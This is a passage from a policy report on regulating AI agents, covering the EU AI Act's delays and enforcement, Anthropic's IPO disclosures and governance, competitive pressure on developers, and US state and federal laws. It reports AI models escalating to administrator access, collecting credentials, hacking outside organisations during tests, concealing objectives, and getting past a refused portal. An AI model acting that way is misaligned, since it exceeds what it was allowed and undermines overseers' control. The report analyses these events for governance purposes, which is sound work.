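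A provider does not need to make every action reversible if it can keep the agent from taking irreversible actions alone, which answers part of the objection about stopping and reversing. The problem of attention remains, since a recruiter may approve 190 drafted rejections as carelessly as programmers approve commands.

Nannini and colleagues also consider agents that change after an assessment. They distinguish three cases, which could look like this in recruitment:

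- The agent chooses among tools that the provider has tested and documented. The original assessment still covers it.
- The agent retrains itself on recruiters' decisions. If the assessment did not anticipate this, the provider may need to repeat it.
- The agent's stored memories gradually make it favour applicants who resemble those the manager has chosen before, and nobody planned this. If the provider can't detect the change, it cannot know whether the assessment still holds.

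Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if the agent's behaviour can drift in ways nobody can trace. They think an agent that cannot meet the Act's requirements should not be on the market, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues see such an agent as evidence that the law fits agents badly.

The second view is the stronger reading of the law, because a product safety law does not excuse a product for being hard to make safe. In practice, though, providers usually assess their own systems, and a provider that cannot trace drift may not notice it either. It could then declare in good faith that its agent complies. The strict reading also applies only to high-risk agents, and many agents are not high-risk.

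The European Commission agrees that the Act covers agents. Its guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, says that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover them, and that a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it poses systemic risk. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Commission has invited bids for technical work on testing agents' safety and security, and MLex's *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* reports that a lawmaker has asked the Commission about plans for a dedicated strategy. Providers therefore know that the law applies to agents but have little official advice on how to comply.

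### Six years and eight months

The rules for an agent that ranks job applicants will take effect six years and eight months after the Commission proposed the Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards, due in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
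| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, but not yet the fines |
| June 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins, including fines for model providers |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply in the eight listed areas |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products |

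The high-risk duties for the eight areas were postponed by 16 months from their original date of August 2026. An open-weight model took less than a third of that time to match the hacking skill of a model that Anthropic had restricted.

Drafting the code of practice was one of the faster parts of the process. Independent experts chaired the work, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. The code is also the instrument that deals most directly with agents. It was quick to draft partly because it has a weaker legal status. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards can give this presumption.

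### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The best-documented cause of the postponement is the lack of technical standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and the standards are supposed to explain how a provider can achieve and demonstrate it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as a reason. The amendment also addressed slow progress in setting up national authorities.

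The standards were difficult to write. According to Nannini and colleagues, more than 1,000 experts contributed, and the draft on risk management alone attracted over 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards depend on one another, so a delay to one can hold up the rest. They also have to cover fundamental rights, which European product standards had not done before. It is much harder for a committee to agree on a fairness test for a recruitment agent than on an overheating test for a machine.

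The role of lobbying in the delay is harder to establish. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports one industry's relief at the result. Companies wanted the delay, but this doesn't show that their lobbying caused it, since the missing standards would have been a problem anyway. The two causes also overlap, because most members of the committee writing the standards come from industry. No public evidence shows that they worked slowly on purpose, but many of their employers had little reason to hurry.

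Evidence of company influence is more direct for the code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that leading American developers had privileged access near the end of drafting and disproportionate influence on the text. Their source is an article that Oueslati co-wrote, so it is not independent support. The Act gives model providers the leading role in drafting the code.

Concern for competitiveness influenced how politicians presented the amendment and probably how willing they were to make it. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it was presented as a way to simplify the rules, lighten burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. Competitiveness was probably not the main cause, since the EU kept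 most of the duties, though it delayed them, and added a ban on apps that generate sexual images without consent.

The standards seem to have made the original date hard for the EU to keep, while industry pressure and worries about competitiveness made a delay politically attractive. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, less than five weeks before the original deadline. A company that had already paid to comply on time gained nothing from the delay, and next time it may wait to see whether the EU postpones the duties again.

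### The standards today

CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one, on providers' quality management, had appeared by October. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well the drafts deal with agents, because most were confidential when Nannini and colleagues examined the process early in the year. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman calls on the Commission to make the work more open. Nannini and colleagues expect the standards to cover agents' autonomy and access to tools. They also cite a more pessimistic report, which predicted that the standards would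 probably "fail to fully address risks from agents". That report is by The Future Society, a policy organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati both work.

Finished standards will still leave providers a lot of discretion. The standard on accuracy describes how to measure it but sets no minimum accuracy a system must reach before a company can sell it. For an agent that ranks job applicants, even the measurement is disputable, because two good recruiters may rank the same people differently.

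### Enforcement

Providers can sell most AI systems without approval from any authority. The provider decides whether its system is high-risk, works out which duties apply and checks that it has met them. The Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. A software firm that wrongly classifies its office agent as low-risk may therefore not hear from a regulator until someone complains.

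Regulators started enforcing most of the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. National market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of other products, generally supervise high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises both.

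In the recruitment example, a national authority would supervise the software firm's agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the agent began rejecting older applicants after the model's developer updated it, the national authority would see the rejections but would have to ask the AI Office or the developer about the update. If the developer sold the same agent itself, the AI Office could investigate both the agent and the model. The amendment has simplified supervision for large developers with their own agents, but not for the many smaller firms that build on other companies' models.

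On paper, the regulators have strong powers. National authorities can inspect business premises without warning, demand documents and data, order a company to withdraw a system and, in some cases, obtain source code. The AI Office can test models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Individuals can complain to a national authority. The Act does not give them a right to sue, but other EU laws may.

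The regulators have few staff for the powers they hold. The unit responsible for evaluating advanced models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The whole AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, but some of them worked on other matters, such as promoting AI research. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. For comparison, METR, a non-profit that focuses on the risks of advanced agents, has 30 staff and no enforcement duties.

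Pay makes the shortage hard to fix. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical staff, in US dollars.

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The EU could pay more, as Britain does, though no public employer can match the companies' salaries. The British institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the Act does not say where the AI Office should get the computing power for its tests. National authorities have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

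### Incidents that have to be reported

Providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against job applicants could qualify. The provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident.

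With agents, it can be hard to tell whether a link exists. If the office agent rejects older applicants, the cause may be the model, the software firm's instructions, a fault in the applicant database, or the manager's request for someone "energetic". A company does not need proof before it reports, because a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough, but it decides for itself how likely the link is. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires system providers to investigate an incident but does not specifically require them to report what they find.

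The first real dispute is about a different limit, the Act's exemption for research and testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product is placed on the market, and many of its duties begin only at that point. The exemption made sense when an unreleased product could hardly harm anyone outside the laboratory.

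The Commission could argue that the Act still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's live systems has arguably become a real-world test, even if nobody planned it. The code of practice also calls for developers to assess risks during a model's development. But the code is voluntary, and a court might not accept that an accident is a form of testing. Even if the Act applies, it might not have shortened the wait in a case like the Medicare breach, because the known harm was slight and a developer could argue that the incident was not serious.

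### Whether broad wording helps

The Act's definition of an AI system covers agents without amendment, and its principle that a person must be able to understand and stop a high-risk system is as relevant to agents as to older software. A more detailed law written in 2021, such as one that listed approved designs, would have needed revision every few months, through a process that took three years the first time.

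Interpretation alone has not been enough to adapt the Act. Its original risk classes could not accommodate general-purpose models, so legislators had to add a chapter during the negotiations. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, they would have had to reopen a finished law. A system's class still depends on its intended purpose, and this part of the Act fits agents worst. The problem is an underlying assumption rather than vague wording. The Act is built on the idea that someone chooses a purpose before the system is used, but an agent's user can change that purpose with one sentence.

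Someone also has to define what broad wording requires in practice. In EU trading law, the main law sets general duties and the Commission's technical rules set precise requirements. The AI Act relies mainly on standards bodies and a voluntary code, and the Commission can write binding "common specifications" only if the standards process fails. Until one of these supplies the detail, each provider decides what "appropriate" oversight means for its own agent. Large developers can afford lawyers to defend their interpretation, while a small firm may spend too much on compliance or ignore the question.

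The Act's general wording is useful for deciding which systems the law covers, but much less useful for telling a company what to do. It would work better if regulators could interpret it quickly and correct bad interpretations. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to continuously monitor how agents behave after release, instead of relying mostly on reports written beforehand, and suggest collecting information from different companies in one place, such as the AI Office. The regulator could then see when an agent's use had changed, for example if it had started ranking job applicants. But this would also give the AI Office, which is short of specialists, a constant stream of records to examine.

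## Anthropic's share sale: commercial pressure on a developer

Regulators are short of staff and each provider interprets its own duties, so much depends on how far developers restrain themselves. Anthropic is a good test because it says it puts safety first, and its share sale required it to describe its business to investors who could sue if it misled them. On 26 October 2026 it filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

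### What Anthropic told investors

A US company that wants to go public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC. Barnes (2026), in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, describes the usual S-1 as part box-checking and part sales pitch. The risk section is there largely to protect the company. Investors who lose money can sue if the document left out something important, so lawyers list every harm they can think of. Shareholders can then hardly claim that the company hid a danger it had disclosed.

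The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of its 335 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's list, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the list from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400 words, so length is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is.

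Anthropic's S-1 filing includes an unusual warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with high autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result". It also says that agents may work faster than human reviewers can follow, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

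Anthropic's most striking warning is that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes this as evidence that companies can admit to almost anything and still go public. Kornbluh is campaigning for stricter laws and does not give the rest of the sentence. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the possibility real enough to tell shareholders about, and it fits the company's more detailed statements about concealment and measurement. But "may" in a list of risks can mean anything from a remote possibility to a firm plan, so the warning does not show that Anthropic has released such a model or intends to.

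Statements about the past are stronger evidence. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, so a company selling shares has a reason to report such incidents. But the SEC does not judge whether a product is safe, and the cover of the filing says that no regulator has approved the shares.

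Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. Investors were not put off. The day before it set the price, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold more shares at a higher price, and they closed their first day 17 per cent above that price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

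### The trust and the founders' vote

Shareholders who want faster growth can usually elect new directors, who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic has made this very difficult by dividing its shares into the classes described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Holder | Voting power | Financial stake from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
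| A company formed by the seven co-founders (one Class F share) | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters | None |
| Public investors (Class A) | One vote per share | Yes |
| Mainly business partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

An investor who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general vote and could not choose most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors can give up some profit for safety without breaking their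 duty to shareholders.

Anthropic's directors can also put shareholders' profits ahead of the public benefit. Delaware law, which governs the company, mostly lets the directors decide how to balance the two and allows only shareholders to sue over that duty. Someone harmed by an Anthropic agent could not use it to challenge the decision to release the agent.

The trust's independence has limits too. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), and its power has no end date, but the company can amend that power. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens their financial motive, although the remaining fifth is still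 a very large fortune. Kornbluh writes that the IPO made hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each. The trust would need these employees' support to hold back a profitable model.

The founders' control ends if their holding company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Even if the trustees are excellent at spotting conflicts of interest, they might still have to rely on the company's researchers to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

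### Bills that continue during a pause

The share structure protects Anthropic from pressure from its shareholders, but not from its suppliers, customers or rivals. By early November the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to an amended filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Spread evenly over two decades, the spending would be $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of a year's revenue at that rate.

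Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can reduce their use quickly. If Anthropic withheld a model and customers left for a rival, it would still have to pay for the computers. Missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting and that some companies were already looking for cheaper models.

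OpenAI is less able to wait. It reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). It therefore lost more than $1 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost about three cents per dollar, with revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure and Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. OpenAI's annualised revenue was widely reported as $70 billion in September, but that figure included an upward adjustment to match Anthropic's method, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly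 unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing" (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026).

Anthropic is in a stronger financial position than its commitments suggest, and could afford to delay a model for several months. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the IPO, which raised about $79 billion more before fees. Falling behind competitors would hurt Anthropic more than the expense of a delay, and Mowshowitz finds in the filing that it will not accept that disadvantage alone. It would accept embedded evaluators, but wants other measures to slow frontier development to apply to the whole industry.

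Anthropic's business plan also depends on speed. Mowshowitz describes the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. In the amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic also says it may soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching it would trigger extra safety rules, which Anthropic set itself and can change.

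### The models neither company has released

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

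OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. Neither company disputed in its reply that the problem exists. The report does not show how many employees hold this view, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. Still, the employees who spoke have seen the test results, which no outside regulator had to approve before the companies began using the models.

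The report is partly evidence of restraint, since both companies were holding back models they could have sold. But a company can still profit from an unreleased model by using it to speed up research on the next one. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. A law that covered only releases would give developers a reason to keep their most autonomous agents inside the company, where fewer outsiders can examine them.

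### Why autonomy sells

Customers buy agents largely to save labour, and every approval step reduces that saving. Suppose a company pays an AI firm $5,000 a month to have an agent process 10,000 invoices, and an employee spends three minutes approving each one. At $40 an hour, the 500 hours of approval cost $20,000, four times the price of the agent. If the AI firm can persuade the customer to drop the approvals, it can triple its price to $15,000 and the customer still saves $10,000.

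Dropping the approvals can make sense for the customer. If the agent makes a $500 mistake on one invoice in a thousand, the mistakes cost $5,000 a month, much less than the checking. Dropping them makes even more financial sense if the employee has been clicking through the approvals without reading them, or if the loss falls on an unpaid supplier.

Sales figures show how much customers value agents. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and growing, and its share of enterprise coding at 54 per cent. These customers also want other things, such as accuracy, so the figures don't isolate the value of autonomy. The 25 per cent increase in pull requests that Anthropic advertises for auto mode is better evidence of that value, since auto mode mainly removes approvals.

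In a report for Apollo Research on how people could lose control of AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect economic and strategic pressure to move AI into riskier work with wider permissions. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task needs and weighing the benefits of extra permissions against the loss of human oversight. A customer can do this for its own business but has little reason to consider the risk to everyone else.

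### A game with two companies

Game theory can show why two companies that would both prefer restraint may not choose it. Suppose companies A and B sell similar agents, and each must decide whether to restrain its agents' autonomy, for example by requiring human approval before consequential actions. The table gives their profits in invented units, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B does not restrain |
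|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not restrain** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by not holding back, because it wins some of B's customers. If B does not restrain itself, A earns 0 by holding back and 2 by not doing so. A earns more without restraint in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or misunderstands the risk.

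A fine can change the result. Suppose a company expects to pay a fine of F if it does not restrain autonomy. If its rival restrains, the company earns 3 with restraint and 4 − F without it, so a fine above 1 makes restraint more profitable. If its rival does not restrain, the company earns 0 with restraint and 2 − F without it, so the fine must exceed 2. With a fine above 2, each company prefers restraint whatever the other does.

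If the fine is between 1 and 2, each company wants to restrain itself only if the other does. A believable promise could then be enough, because neither would gain by breaking it. With no fine, each company does better by breaking its promise, which is a weakness of voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026.

These are expected fines, so they depend on the chance of getting caught. If the regulator detects one violation in four, a fine of F costs the company F/4 on average, so F has to exceed 8, twice the most a company can earn in this game. If the regulator detects half of all violations, the fine only has to exceed 4. Better detection can therefore replace very large fines, but the Medicare case showed how long an incident can stay hidden.

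Actual fines may be too small to deter developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the EU AI Act's maximum fine for model providers, 3 per cent of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine would be about $500 million. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Only part of that growth came from autonomy, and revenue is not profit, but a company could reasonably treat the fine as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the product would be a much greater threat.

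Playing more than once can also help the companies keep to the arrangement. Suppose each company shows restraint as long as the other does, and abandons it for good after a violation. A company that breaks the arrangement gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the future loss is d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d), which is greater than 1 when d is more than one half. A company this patient would therefore keep to the arrangement without any fine.

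But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing, and their strongest models are secret. The threat of future retaliation also means little if a company believes that the first to close the loop will win for good. A third developer could also spoil the arrangement, especially one that publishes open weights and that the regulator can't fine.

### Customers who want control

The payoff of 0 for a company that is alone in showing restraint is probably too low. Some customers would pay for a more controllable agent, and others would find it expensive to switch. PitchBook notes that Claude Code is built so deeply into customers' development and compliance systems that a better rival model does not easily displace it.

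Suppose cautious customers such as banks and hospitals raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 2.5. A company would then do better to restrain if its rival does not (2.5 rather than 2), but it would still do better not to restrain if its rival does (4 rather than 3). The market would split between one company selling control and another selling autonomy. In this version, customer demand could support a careful developer but would not remove the careless one.

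Microsoft seems to expect such demand. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the draft would have stopped when the Medicare portal refused access and reported that it could not find the figure.

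Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). Large organisations already know how to manage insiders. A bank, for example, limits which accounts an employee can open, records what they do and requires a second signature for large payments. But the prospect of dismissal or prison also deters employees, and it is unclear what would deter a model in the same way.

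Microsoft has not yet shown that stronger controls attract customers. It had not used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. The company also sells security software, so it profits when customers worry about insiders. Programmers' behaviour suggests that some users prefer fewer controls, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off. Controls could still attract buyers, because the manager who buys an agent for its controls is often not the employee whose work they delay.

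Some customers also want the developer to set fewer limits. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Nolan reports, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and it warns investors that it could lose other customers over the dispute.

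Anthropic unilaterally restricted how its models could be used and accepted the cost, which a company would not do in the simple game. The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. But it limited only a few uses that most customers do not need. Requiring human approval in ordinary office work would affect far more of its sales.

Customers also pay mainly for protection against harm to themselves. A bank will pay to stop an agent from emptying its accounts, but has less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other organisations' websites. Services Australia was not a customer for the agent that entered its portal, and had no say in how much autonomy OpenAI gave the agent.

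## The United States: state laws, federal bills and voluntary commitments

A law can require every developer to protect outsiders as well as customers, so that no company loses sales because it alone is careful. Most leading developers are American, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law dedicated to the safety of advanced models. California and New York had passed such laws. The White House relied mainly on companies' promises.

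### What California dropped after 2024

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, in August 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations in training. That computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

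The California Legislature's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They would also have had to publish their protocols and submit to external audits, according to The Decoder. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The shutdown requirement also covered only models that developers directly controlled, so it would not have applied to copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded.

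Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that it would impose strict standards on large models even for basic tasks but miss small specialised models that might be just as dangerous, giving the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that it might have to act without Congress.

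Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of that law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Have outsiders audit compliance | Yes | No, but the plan must describe any use of outside assessors | No |
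| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

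The enacted state laws kept duties to publish and report but dropped those that could have stopped a developer from training or releasing a model. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. She presented the amended law as a common benchmark with California.

Newsom's stated objection does not explain the change very well, because SB 53 still selects models by computation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses smaller models only by noting that they may need further legislation and by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year. The main difference is that SB 53 costs developers much less. According to its preamble, the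 major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue.

The maximum penalties also shrank. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Anthropic brings in that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

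SB 53 still constrains large developers, because breaking their own published safety frameworks violates state law. A developer can loosen its framework, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries matter because Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models than the ones they sell. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which is useful given the claim that OpenAI executives pressed staff to stay quiet about the wiki incident.

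The public will learn little from these reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and requires the emergency office to publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only above the same high threshold of casualties or damage that limits the duty to report incidents.

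The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. California may now revive some of the provisions it dropped. Kornbluh reports that proposals in an expert report commissioned by Newsom would require developers to prove that their shutdown mechanism works, let the state order a dangerous model shut down, and have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. The agent incidents of 2026 have made these measures easier to defend than they were in 2024, when the danger was mostly a forecast.

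### Federal attempts to override the states

State legislatures introduced about 370 AI measures in the first half of 2026, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026). A company that sells nationwide could face dozens of different definitions and reporting deadlines. This is a reasonable argument for a single federal law, and developers have often made it. But a federal law can either set a minimum that states may exceed or forbid states to regulate AI at all. If it forbade them and the federal rules were weak, states could not fill the gaps.

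Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, as AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises. Congress has not enacted the framework.

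Under SB 53, California's emergency office can recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with both. This is a gentler solution than a federal override because it would remove duplicate paperwork but keep the duty to report. It should satisfy companies that mainly want consistency, though those that want fewer rules would still prefer an override.

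Both sides of the dispute have funded political groups. Leading the Future, which is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes what it considers excessive state regulation. It announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are not either side's total spending, and they do not show whether a donation changed any legislator's vote.

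The effect of industry pressure is easier to see in the 2026 executive order on AI, because its text changed before Trump signed it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described how the White House was preparing in May to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. A consultant quoted by PPC Land, a trade publication, said Trump delayed signing after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. Trump himself said he cancelled the May signing because the United States was leading China and the order might "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reports. The order he signed in June allows 30 days for review, and taking part is voluntary.

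### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. They accepted four layers of control:

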